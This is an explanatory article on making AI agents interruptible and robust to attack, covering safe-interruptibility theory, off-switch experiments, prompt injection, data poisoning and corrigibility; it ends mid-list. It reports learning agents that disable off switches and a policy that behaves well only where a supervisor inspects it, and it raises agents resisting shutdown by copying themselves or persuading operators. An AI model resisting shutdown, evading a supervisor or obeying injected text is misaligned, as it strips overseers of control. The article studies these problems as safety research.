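# Interrupting AI systems and defending them against attack: two near-term safety research goals

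## What it means to interrupt an AI system and to defend it

Safety researchers try to make AI systems interruptible and robust to attack. A system is interruptible when its operator, the person or organisation entitled to direct and stop it, can interrupt it whenever needed and the system does not work against this. It is robust to the degree that it keeps behaving as intended while somebody deliberately tries to make it misbehave. The early theory of interruption dealt with small learning programs in simulated worlds, but much of the current concern is with software that reads email, writes code and spends money for its operator. In such software the two properties are connected, because anyone who can feed it false instructions may be able to keep it running, or stop it, against the operator's will.

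### Learning agents and language-model agents

An AI model is a program that developers obtain largely by fitting it to data instead of writing out its rules. An AI system is a model together with the parts around it, such as a user interface or a content filter. An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps, rather than only answering. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which grew out of a conference with participants from eleven countries, adds that an agent works "with little to no human oversight". That is much of the reason for wanting a reliable way to stop an agent.

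Some agents learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is a number its designers use to express how well things are going. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. This produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The designers choose the rewards, but they find out which policy those rewards produce only after training.

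A language-model agent is built differently. Its core is a language model, which has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. Because the model can only produce text, a harness, which is ordinary software, connects it to tools, files and accounts and executes the actions the model specifies in its text. When the model writes a request to open a document, the harness opens it and adds the contents to the text that the model works from next. The operator's instructions, the user's message and a stranger's web page therefore all reach the model in the same stream of text. A stop order can go to the model as words, which the model may or may not act on, or to the harness as a command, which can take effect whatever the model writes.

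### What an operator needs in order to interrupt

An interruption is any human intervention that pauses, overrides, redirects or ends what a system is doing. A shutdown is an interruption that ends the system's operation. Being able to interrupt a system whenever needed involves at least five separate requirements, and there are everyday examples of each one failing.

An order to stop must first reach the system. The stop mechanism is everything the order passes through, including the person who gives it and the process, permission or machine it halts. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law allocates the power to halt things, recounts an accident at a Massachusetts transit station in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught and tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing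 the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Nothing in the account points to a fault in the button, but no rider gave the order to stop.

When ordered to stop, the whole system has to halt. A printer fails to do this when it keeps printing pages from its own memory after the job is cancelled, and agents that delegate work can fail in the same way on a larger scale. Perez warns that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. The operator needs a record of what is running to know what to stop, so *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which deals with large groups of interacting agents, calls for reliable tracking of every sub-process that an agent has started or handed to others.

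The system must also neither prevent interruptions nor provoke them, as a pupil does when he makes noise to get sent out of a lesson he dislikes. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows how a machine can learn to avoid interruption without any malice in its design. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains on half of the trips outside, and a human has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so those trips earn nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot does better if it stays inside. The designers wanted it to carry boxes and never meant the shutdowns to be part of the task, but the shutdowns changed what it learns to do.

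Whether an agent gains by avoiding shutdown or by seeking it depends on the reward it expects if it keeps running. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) considers the case where shutdown gives a return of zero. An agent that expects positive reward then gains by preventing shutdown, one that expects negative reward gains by switching itself off, and only one that expects exactly zero gains from neither.

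Stopping a system can itself cause damage, so the system has to come to rest in a safe state, where it does no further harm. Cutting the power may not be enough. An escalator that stops suddenly can injure the people standing on it, so Perez counts needless use of the stop button as a failure, along with not using it when needed. Orseau and Armstrong account for this in their formal scheme, where the operator's signal temporarily hands control to a separate interruption policy. That policy may stop all motion or make the robot step away from a cliff edge.

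The operator should also be able to undo, where possible, the effects a system has already had. Stopping the system does not reverse them, just as closing a mail program does not bring back a message sent to the wrong list. Perez mentions that an AI agent can liquidate a portfolio or erase a file system. An operator can restore the files if somebody made a backup, but may not be able to buy the shares back at the price they sold for.

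These requirements conflict. An instant stop leaves the system no time to take steps toward a safe state, but letting it finish those steps means it can still act to some extent after the order to stop.

The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus defines an agent as interruptible if human operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse its actions safely and at any point, and the agent has no way to tamper with the mechanism. Unlike Orseau and Armstrong's definition, this one includes undoing what the agent has done. It also includes redirection, which covers the common case in which the operator wants to correct the work without ending it.

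A system can satisfy the clause on tampering and still learn to avoid interruption. The warehouse robot never touches its off switch. It stays indoors, where nobody has reason to use the switch, so it would pass a test for tampering even though the interruptions have already changed its behaviour. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives a more dangerous case, with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, but never when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Braking slows both cars and reduces their reward. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam no longer dares to brake, even on snow, although his brake still works. A definition based on what operators *can* do has a similar gap, since the riders at the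 station could have stopped the escalator but didn't.

Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to be interruptible only in the ways its designers specify, not by anyone at any time, and they mention a digitally signed message as one possible signal. A mechanism that has to accept the operator's order and refuse a stranger's needs a way to tell them apart, and an attacker can target it.

### What it takes to call a system robust

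An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system misbehave through its inputs, its training data or its training process. A system can be called robust only relative to a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what the attacker can change and what counts as success. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of attackers who collude, describes an attacker by their objectives, their capabilities, and their knowledge of and access to the model and its data.

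An agent that sorts a company's email could face different kinds of attacker. In one threat model, the attacker is a stranger who can send messages to the inbox, knows nothing about the software behind it, and succeeds if the agent forwards a confidential file. The stranger could use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a language-model agent reads. In another, the attacker is a contractor who supplies part of the training data and succeeds if the model, months later, misfiles every message that contains a certain word. This is data poisoning, which means planting examples in training data to change what a model learns. The agent might withstand every attack by the stranger but none by the contractor, so a buyer learns very little from a claim that it is "robust" unless the claim specifies the threat model.

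Percentages have the same problem. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, holds that attack success rates cannot be compared across threat models. Equal rates can describe different risks. One may measure how often a hidden trigger causes an action the attacker chose, while another measures how often a visual patch makes a robot fail at its task.

A successful attack also needs a careful definition, because models make many mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) sets four conditions: a feasible path for the attacker, a stated threat model, an observable behaviour of the system, and a violation of something the system is meant to achieve. A model may also respond differently to the same input each time, so the evidence may have to be a success rate over many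 attempts. If a defence stops 99% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times still has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

An adversarial attack targets a model's behaviour and can leave intact the resources that a conventional cyberattack goes after, such as passwords, servers and databases. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe an assistant that summarises alerts for a company's security staff. The attacker plants text in material that the assistant later retrieves. If the assistant treats the text as an instruction rather than as evidence, it may downgrade a serious incident and fail to pass it to a human analyst. Because the attacker has breached no server and stolen no password, an inspection of the company's machines and accounts might find nothing wrong.

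One incident can combine a conventional break-in with an attack through text the model reads, in either order. An attacker may break into a document store and leave text there for the model. Or the attacker may plant the text first, and the agent then uses its own valid credentials to copy out the data. Such an agent is what security engineers call a confused deputy, a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. Access controls do not easily catch this, because the credentials are genuine and the agent has permission to take each step. Guarding only the model does not stop an attacker from opening the document store with a stolen password. An attacker can also target a stop mechanism through the servers and accounts that carry the order, or through the model if the order depends on the model's reading of it.

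### Why researchers call both goals near-term

A goal is "near-term" here if researchers can define it and test whether existing systems meet it without first deciding what values an AI should have. For example, a tester can observe whether a robot halted, or whether a planted email changed what an agent did.

The pairing appears in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). *AI Magazine* had published the paper in 2015, and it formed the basis of an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. Among its short-term priorities, the paper divides research on robust AI into four areas: verification (whether the engineers built the system right), validity (whether they built the right system), security (preventing intentional manipulation by unauthorised parties) and control (human command over a system already in operation). It explains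 control with the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

Questions about values belong to validity, and Russell and colleagues concede that nobody can verify a specification, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition. Control is meant for cases where the specification turns out to be wrong, so it cannot wait for a correct one. Orseau and Armstrong set values aside. They assume that the operator has already designed a correct reward function and ask only how to keep human interventions from distorting what the agent learns. They prove that some standard learning algorithms already meet their definition. Neither goal is fully independent of values, because somebody has to decide what a safe state is for a half-finished bank transfer, and "intended behaviour" is itself a specification. But these are judgements about one system, and its operator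 can make them.

Near-term research takes up the part of each problem that people can already test, however distant the danger may be. Russell and colleagues also list security and control among their long-term priorities, where they worry that a system choosing the best actions for a task would avoid deactivation, since this would keep it from finishing. Researchers call a system without this tendency corrigible. Leike and colleagues ran their tests on grids of at most ten squares by ten, but they chose the problems with very powerful future agents in mind and call them long-term challenges. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, points out that the 2016 result leaves much of the long-term problem unaddressed. The result covers what an agent learns after an actual interruption, but not an agent that foresees a shutdown before it has ever undergone one.

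By 2017, research on the two goals had begun to overlap. El Mhamdi and colleagues observe that Adam might be malicious instead of nervous, and might brake in a pattern that teaches Bob's car to drive dangerously. Interruption would then be a way to attack a learning system, and they argue that safe interruptibility protects against operators who behave arbitrarily badly. Leike and colleagues include safe interruptibility and robustness to adversaries in one test suite, but classify them as different kinds of problem. Each test has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. The reward and the score are the same in the adversary test, so a better learner should do better on both. But the agent in the interruptibility test earns the most reward by disabling its own off switch, so a better learner may get a worse hidden score.

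El Mhamdi and colleagues wrote that installing a kill switch is not a technical challenge, and that the difficulty lies in training an agent not to avoid it. That seems right for one robot with one power supply. It is harder to support for an agent whose parts run on several companies' machines, where, as Perez argues, many actors share control. The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes interruptibility and adversarial resilience, the capacity to withstand, detect and recover from attacks, among its ten principles for managing AI agents. It lists interruptibility under operation and monitoring, and adversarial resilience under testing and deployment. A developer could work through both headings separately and never test whether an agent still stops while it is under attack.

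## Learning agents that neither avoid nor seek interruption

An agent like the warehouse robot can learn to avoid its stop button without any information about what the button is for. Many learning algorithms estimate how much reward follows each action. An interruption usually reduces that reward, so the algorithm lowers its estimate for whatever the agent did beforehand, and the agent shifts towards actions that lead to fewer interruptions. These can include staying indoors or blocking the button. If interruptions instead increase the reward, for example because the operator always carries the robot to its charger, the agent learns to provoke them in the same way.

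Some simple remedies don't work well. Designers could switch off learning whenever someone presses the button, but Riedl and Harrison point out in *Enter the Matrix* (2017) that this may amount to ending the trial early, which still reduces the agent's reward. They propose moving the interrupted agent into a simulated world, where it keeps collecting reward as if it had not been interrupted. That requires a simulation good enough to stand in for the task. Designers could also delete the interrupted stretches from the agent's records, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to bias what the agent learns.

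### The probability of obeying

Orseau and Armstrong leave the agent's observations alone and change its behaviour instead. Because the interruption policy chooses the actions in the agent's place, the agent's records look as if the agent had picked those actions itself. Their scheme has three parts. The initiation function, I, takes the history so far and returns a number from 0 to 1. It might return 1 when the operator has pressed the button, or when a sensor has detected a cliff edge. The second part is the interruption policy, π_INT. The last part, θ (theta), is the probability that the agent obeys. At each step the agent acts according to

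θ · I · π_INT + (1 − θ · I) · π

which means that it follows the interruption policy with probability θ · I and its own policy, π, the rest of the time. The designers set θ. It does not describe how often anyone presses the button, only how often the agent complies once somebody has.

The button sometimes fails on purpose because setting θ to 1 from the start can keep the agent from learning its task. Suppose the warehouse robot can tell a wet yard from a dry one, and the operator stops it whenever the yard is wet. If the robot always obeys, it never carries a box across a wet yard, and its estimate of the reward for doing so stays at its initial value. If that value is zero and half the days are wet, the algorithm values going out at 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting, and keeps the robot indoors, which the designers wanted to prevent. The robot has to disobey occasionally to learn the actual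 reward for crossing a wet yard.

The operator still wants a button that works, so θ has to rise towards 1. Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules that allow enough exploration. In one, θ equals 1 − c/√n, where n counts the agent's visits to the current state and c is a constant of at most 1. With c at 1, the agent has a one in ten chance of ignoring an order on its hundredth visit and a one in a hundred chance on its ten-thousandth. In the other, θ equals 1 − c/log t, where t counts time steps. With c at 1, the agent still ignores about 7% of orders after a million steps. A smaller constant makes the agent more obedient but slows its exploration. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster. El Mhamdi and colleagues, who use similar schedules, note that these allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that a faster rise may be enough in practice. The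 operator of a dangerous machine would presumably set θ to 1 from the start and accept that the proofs no longer cover the states in which he always intervenes.

### What counts as safely interruptible

The informal idea is that an agent should go on learning its task as if no further interruption would ever come. To make this exact, Orseau and Armstrong take the history that the agent has actually produced, interruptions included, and compare two futures that start from it. In one future the agent follows its own learned policy π without interruption. In the other it follows the best possible policy, π*, also without interruption. Let V stand for the expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence of θ rising to 1 for which

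V(π*) − V(π) → 0 as time goes on.

The strong version of the definition requires the gap itself to converge to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time. Under the weak version, the agent may still have lapses as long as they become rare enough.

The definition has to hold for every interruption policy, so it covers cases where an operator interrupts at odd moments and makes the robot do pointless things. It does not account for damage already done, because the two futures it compares both start from the agent's current state. A robot that has driven off a cliff satisfies the definition once it is at the bottom, since no other policy would do better from there.

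### Q-learning and Sarsa in the warehouse

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) is the total reward the algorithm expects after the agent takes action a in state s. After each step the algorithm moves the entry part of the way towards a new target. Let r be the reward just received, s′ the next state, α the learning rate and γ the discount, a factor that shrinks later rewards. The Q-learning update is

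Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state. The Sarsa update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · Q(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next. The name Sarsa spells out what goes into it: state, action, reward, state, action.

The warehouse example shows the difference if each job begins at the door and ends when the robot is back inside, and γ is 1, meaning no discounting. At the door, the robot can sort a box, which earns 0.6 and ends the job, or go out, which earns nothing yet. Outside, it can carry in a box for a reward of 1. On half of the trips, the operator overrides it and it executes a halt instead, which earns 0. Both algorithms learn that carrying is worth 1 and halting is worth 0, but they differ in how they pass these values back to the decision at the door.

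Suppose the current estimate for going out is 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.5. After a trip without interruption, both algorithms raise the estimate to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. After an interrupted trip, Sarsa uses the value of the halt, because that is what the robot did, and the estimate drops to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available outside, which is still carrying a box, so the estimate rises to 0.9, just as it would without the interruption. With a learning rate that shrinks over time, Sarsa's estimate settles at the average of 1 and 0, which is 0.5. This is less than 0.6, so the robot stays in. Q-learning's estimate approaches 1, so the robot keeps going out.

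Sarsa needs only a small fix. In Orseau and Armstrong's version, Safe Sarsa, the update draws a′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the operator imposed. Under that policy, the agent nearly always carries when it is outside, so the estimate for going out approaches 1 here too.

The Sarsa robot earns more, though, at 0.6 per job. The Q-learning robot earns 1 on half of its jobs and nothing on the others, an average of 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong prove the general point with a smaller example, in which each reward counts half as much as the one before. The agent can earn 1 per step on a route where interruptions happen or 0.9 per step in a place where they never do. Without interruptions, the first choice is worth 2 and the second 1.8. Once the agent obeys at least half of the orders, the first is worth no more than 1.75, and an agent that maximises its actual reward moves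 to the place without interruptions and stays there. Safe interruptibility therefore means giving up some reward, and designers must want the boxes brought in from outside enough to accept the loss.

Safely interruptible agents also learn nothing from being interrupted, even though an operator usually has a reason for pressing the button. They will enter the same situation again and rely on the operator to interrupt them again. Orseau and Armstrong can accept this because they assume that the reward function is already correct. An operator who interrupts because the reward is wrong has to change the reward as well.

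### What the proofs cover

Q-learning and Safe Sarsa satisfy the strong version of the definition, and ordinary Sarsa fails even the weak one. The proofs assume a finite number of states, bounded rewards, learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. This last assumption fails for a robot that breaks when it falls off a loading dock, which is the kind of accident an operator most needs the button to prevent.

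The difficulty arises only for agents that keep learning while people interrupt them. If the designers train an agent to the best policy without interruptions, then freeze that policy and add the override, the agent is safely interruptible whichever learning algorithm they used.

Q-learning with a table is a weak learner, so Orseau and Armstrong also ask whether a very capable learner can have the property. They study an idealised agent, adapted from earlier work by Lattimore and Hutter, that no computer could run. The agent has a numbered list of possible environments and acts as if it were in the first one that fits everything it has observed. It occasionally explores with bursts of random actions, which get longer over time. In the original design the bursts were so rare that θ could have risen only as 1 − 1/log(log t). Orseau and Armstrong make them more frequent and prove that the agent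 is then weakly safely interruptible, with θ equal to 1 − 1/log(t + 1), in every deterministic, computable environment.

They offer this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. It shows that an agent can be a very capable learner and still be indifferent to interruption. But this agent is indifferent because its designers chose to leave the override out of its planning. The proof gives no reason to expect the same of a capable agent built for another purpose.

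### Overrides that become part of the environment

The results for Q-learning hold only if the interruption replaces the agent's action and the software records the action that the agent executed. If the warehouse software instead logged every interrupted trip as "carry a box, reward 0", because the robot had been about to carry one, the interruption would become part of the environment that the robot learns from. The value of carrying would then fall to 0.5, and Q-learning would keep the robot indoors just as Sarsa does.

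Leike and colleagues met this problem in 2017, when they tested the theory experimentally. Their agent moves across a small grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses one point per step. The direct route passes through a cell where, half of the time, an interruption holds the agent until the episode ends after 100 steps. A detour takes it over a button that disables the interruption. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gives the length of the direct route as eight steps and the detour as twelve. The direct route therefore earns 42 points or loses 100, an average of −29, while the detour earns 38 every time, so an agent that maximises its reward presses the button. The hidden safety score counts only the episodes without an interruption, so the direct route scores higher on it, with 42 points against 38.

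The team trained two algorithms that use neural networks in place of tables. Rainbow is an elaboration of Q-learning, and A2C adjusts its policy directly from the rewards it collects while following it. Each trained for a million steps per run, and the team discarded the worst quarter of the runs because training was unstable. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow was indifferent to the interruptions, as the theory predicts, but only after the team changed its code so that when it proposed to move left and the interruption forced it to move up, it learned from "up". Leike and colleagues also concede that their safety score only approximates the formal definition, and that it can fail if an agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming.

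### Algorithms that ignore, avoid or exploit an override

Rainbow is an off-policy algorithm, meaning it can learn about the best policy while the agent follows a different one. A2C and Sarsa are on-policy and learn about the policy the agent is following. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this distinction does not predict what an algorithm will do, although for a while it seemed to explain the difference in their behavior.

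Langlois and Everitt add one element to the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning: a function that determines which action the agent executes, given its policy and the current state. The function can represent an operator's override, a hard limit on what a robot may do, or a damaged motor. They then work out what each algorithm optimises when such a function is in place. Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if actions were never modified. Virtual Sarsa, a version of Sarsa that takes the next action from the agent's own policy, much as Safe Sarsa does, converges to the same policy even though it is on-policy.

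Ordinary Sarsa, called Empirical Sarsa in the paper, takes account of overrides in later steps but not in the present one. It can avoid overrides by steering towards situations where they are rarer. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a whole policy and keep those with the highest total reward, can go further and produce a policy that does not trigger the override.

A task with a supervisor illustrates this. The agent chooses between doing a job for real and doing it in a simulation, but 10% of the time it gets the setting it didn't choose. In either setting, it can complete the job honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 2 in reality and 0 in simulation, while exploiting the flaw earns 3 in reality and 1 in simulation. Before the agent acts for real, the supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces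 the agent to abort, with a penalty of 3. Always choosing reality and working honestly would earn 1.8 on average.

Langlois and Everitt ran the same four algorithms on the off-switch grid and on another grid from Leike and colleagues. In the second grid, a bottle of whisky on the agent's path gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random. The average rewards in the table follow from the payoffs just given.

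| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour under the supervisor | Average reward there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses reality, exploits everywhere, gets caught | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses reality, exploits everywhere, gets caught | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and exploits there | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Chooses reality, works honestly in the simulation, exploits in reality | 2.7 |

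Evolution strategies earned the highest reward by producing a policy that behaves well only where the supervisor checks it. Langlois and Everitt argue that the two algorithms with the lowest reward are preferable, because they repeatedly run into the supervisor and so make the flaw in the reward obvious. A developer who selects algorithms by reward would choose evolution strategies instead.

The off-switch and whisky columns are exact opposites. An algorithm that ignores the operator's overrides also ignores damage to its own control, because in both cases something changes the action after the policy chooses it. Designers can sometimes get the right behaviour in both tasks by recording the two cases differently. If the software logs the executed action after an operator's override but the intended action after the whisky, Q-learning ignores the operator and learns to avoid the whisky. This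 works only when the change depends on what the policy would do in the current state. It would not work for the supervisor, who inspects what the policy does in other states.

Some of the experimental results were less clear. In the off-switch task, single runs of Virtual Sarsa went back and forth between strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate. They also tested REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient algorithm, which makes actions more likely when high reward follows them. The task was to choose among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, with an override that favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. Evolution strategies exploited the override and averaged 0.55. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa kept choosing the first action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices between the first two actions and did worst, at −0.54. Langlois and Everitt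 note that it behaves differently from every other algorithm they analysed and leave the explanation to future work.

### Several learners on one road

Using Q-learning in every car does not solve the problem of Adam's and Bob's self-driving cars. When Adam brakes, he overrides his own car's action, so his car can ignore the interruption. But he does not override Bob's car, which processes the slowdown as ordinary traffic and learns from it to tailgate. The assumption that an interruption is not part of the environment therefore holds for Adam's car but not for Bob's.

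El Mhamdi and colleagues also need a new definition, because the old one compares an agent with the best possible policy. With several learners there may be no such policy, since what is best for Bob's car depends on what Adam's car does, and both keep changing. Their alternative, dynamic safe interruptibility, looks at single steps of learning and sets two conditions. The first is that some sequence of θ rising to 1 still lets the agents try every action in every state infinitely often. The second is that interruptions do not affect how the agents update their estimates:

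P(next Q | current Q, state, actions, θ) = P(next Q | current Q, state, actions)

Given the current estimates, the state and the actions, the probability of any particular new estimate does not depend on θ.

Whether a group of Q-learners meets the second condition depends on what each of them records. A joint-action learner observes every agent's action and keeps an entry for each combination, while an independent learner keeps entries only for its own actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues show the difference with two agents that each choose 0 or 1 and receive a reward of 1 if they match. Interruptions push the first agent to 0 and the second to 1. If the second agent already prefers 1, it plays 0 only when exploration selects 0 and no interruption takes hold. The probability of this is (ε/2) · (1 − θ), where ε is the rate of exploration. With ε at 0.1, choosing 0 produces a match for the first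 agent 5% of the time if there are no interruptions and 0.5% of the time if θ is 0.9. An independent learner records only that it chose 0, so its estimate depends on how often people interrupt the other agent. A joint-action learner has separate entries for "0 and 0", worth 1, and "0 and 1", worth 0. Interruptions change how often it updates each entry but not the reward it receives for that combination.

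Joint-action learners with a suitable update rule, such as Q-learning's, therefore satisfy the definition. However, with ten agents and four actions each, a joint-action learner needs more than a million entries for every state, while an independent learner needs only four. The guarantee covers only an agent's estimates, not the choices it makes with them. If Bob's car picks its action by predicting what Adam's car will do, the prediction includes Adam's habit of braking, so the interruptions still influence the behaviour of Bob's car. El Mhamdi and colleagues recognise this and say that the second condition would have to cover anything else the policy depends on. Interruptions can also make the agents practise some situations more than others, and so make them more likely to settle on a particular one of several stable outcomes.

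For independent learners, the remedy is to discard every step in which any agent in the group was interrupted. Each agent receives a signal after every step showing whether this happened. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the remaining data look just like data from a group without interruptions. Bob's car would then learn only from stretches in which Adam left the controls alone, and it would find no advantage in tailgating.

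This is compatible with Orseau and Armstrong's warning about deleting interrupted stretches. Deletion is harmless here because whether an interruption happens depends on the state before the step, not on where the step leads. If the software instead marked a step as interrupted whenever a car skidded, the agents would discard every skid and learn that skidding is impossible. In practice, somebody has to decide when an interruption began, and people usually grab the wheel because something has just gone wrong.

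All of these proofs are for agents that store what they learn in tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that a neural network might overfit to the states that interruptions push it into, and they suggest training it more often on experience from long after the last interruption.

### Handing control back

An agent can be indifferent to interruptions and still cope badly with them. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) extends Langlois and Everitt's model to drones that see only part of their surroundings and carry memory from step to step. The experiments compare matched flights with and without an override, varying the override's trigger, its length and how the supervisor steers. Overrides left less usable information about the task in the drone's memory, and the risk of a collision rose after the supervisor handed control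 back. Drones with any of three redesigned memory architectures coped better with overrides and flew just as well without them. The theory of safe interruptibility doesn't cover this problem because it concerns what an agent eventually learns, not how the agent performs in the seconds after a particular interruption.

An agent that acts as if no interruption will ever come also does not prepare for planned ones. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that its operator switches off every night at 2 a.m. The operator does not want the robot to resist, but he would like it to put down what it is carrying at 1:55. Orseau and Armstrong think planned interruptions may need a completely different solution.

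### Language-model agents

Little of this carries over directly to agents built on language models. Q-learning ignores interruptions because of the maximum in its update, and developers commonly train language models with methods that have no such step. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, use one of these methods, group relative policy optimisation. It samples several attempts at the same task and makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average. Like REINFORCE, it is a policy-gradient method. Langlois and Everitt did not explain REINFORCE's response to overrides, and Leike and colleagues count policy-gradient methods among those that are not safely interruptible unless modified.

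How a developer scores interrupted runs could therefore matter a great deal. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task and operators halt two of them. The halted attempts score 0 and the others score 1. The halted attempts fall below the average of 0.5, so training makes the model less likely to repeat what it did in them. If the model announced risky steps in advance only in those attempts, training discourages such announcements. Dropping the halted attempts avoids that penalty but brings back the bias from selective deletion, because operators tend to halt runs that are going wrong.

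Most language-model agents do not update their weights while they work, so stopping one today does not teach it anything. Interruptions could affect later behavior if a developer trains the next version on records of interrupted sessions, or if an agent keeps notes from one session to the next. Interruptions may also be among a language model's observations, which Orseau and Armstrong's scheme avoids. For example, if the harness adds a line to the text reporting that the user stopped the last command, the model can respond to it. Training text also includes discussion of off switches, so a language model may foresee a shutdown without ever having undergone one, a case that Yudkowsky found missing from the 2016 result.

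Practical guidance for these agents does not depend on their being indifferent to interruption. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, under the control of the surrounding system. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a study of language-model agents, uses "interruptible" in a different sense, to describe web agents that adapt when a user changes the request halfway through a task.

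Two studies from 2026 tested language models on the off-switch grid itself. Çağatan and Zhao gave four models the grid as text, with a list of possible moves, and told them nothing about the goal, the rewards or the interruption. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps. GPT-4.1-mini had a hidden safety score of −46, close to the worst possible, which suggests that it hardly ever reached the goal. GPT-5-mini scored −18. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41, about the maximum, but its written reasoning showed that it had misunderstood the grid. It took the letter I, which marks the interruption cell, for an object to collect, and when the interruption froze it there, it concluded that it had picked the object up. Its high score is therefore poor evidence that it accepted interruption. The low scores are equally poor evidence of resistance, because a model that cannot find the goal has no reason to avoid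 interruption. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, but on other grids, so their study doesn't show how training would affect a language model's behavior on this one.

Gallego gave his models more information. He described the grid's layout and mechanics to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, without mentioning safety, and let each plan a full sequence of moves. Without safety feedback, Claude's uninterrupted runs took the twelve-step detour over the button, whether or not Claude could reflect on its rewards between rounds. Gallego then added a one-bit warning for each step on which the agent touched the button, and had the model write rules for itself after every three episodes. Within three rounds, Claude took the direct route in all three repetitions of the experiment. It still did so when half of the harmless steps also triggered a warning. Gemini's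 results were mixed. It seldom pressed the button under any condition, and its median score was 14 both with the warnings and without any feedback.

The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, so everything Claude learned was in the rules it wrote. In one rule, it described cell B as a dangerous hazard and cell I as safe. Claude had learned to avoid one square from warnings by someone who already knew the square was off limits. This is not indifference to interruption, and it would not help with an off switch that the warnings had never covered.

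## Whether a goal-directed agent has reason to accept a stop

The warehouse robot began to stay indoors only after people had shut it down many times. An agent that plans ahead may not need that experience, because it can foresee that a shutdown would leave its task unfinished. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts such an agent with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero has no information about the people who could turn it off and no way to hinder them, so they can stop it whenever they want. Developers now give agents web browsers, robot limbs and ways to talk to people. An agent with these tools might copy itself to another server or talk its operator out of stopping it.

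### Why staying on helps with most goals

An AI system can have a reason to avoid shutdown without a built-in survival instinct. Some intermediate aims are useful for a very wide range of final aims, and staying in operation is one of them. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) developed this idea, known as instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell's often-repeated version is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", meaning that a robot sent for coffee has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it has no concern for its own existence.

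*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies the same reasoning to corrections of every kind. The agent in the paper maximises expected utility, meaning that it gives each outcome a number, weights the numbers by probability, and takes the action with the highest total. If its programmers discover that they gave it the wrong goal and prepare to replace that goal, the agent rates their plan by the goal it has now. A future in which it pursues something else usually scores badly by that goal. The agent may know that its programmers intended the other goal, but this knowledge does not change the scores. This knowledge could even give the agent a reason to behave as intended until it is strong enough to avoid correction.

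Researchers in this field say that agents "want" and "prefer" things, but the words need not imply an inner life. Thornley uses them for an agent that acts as if it had beliefs and preferences.

### Corrigibility and the price of indifference

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. They set four minimum conditions:

- The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
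- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the fault.
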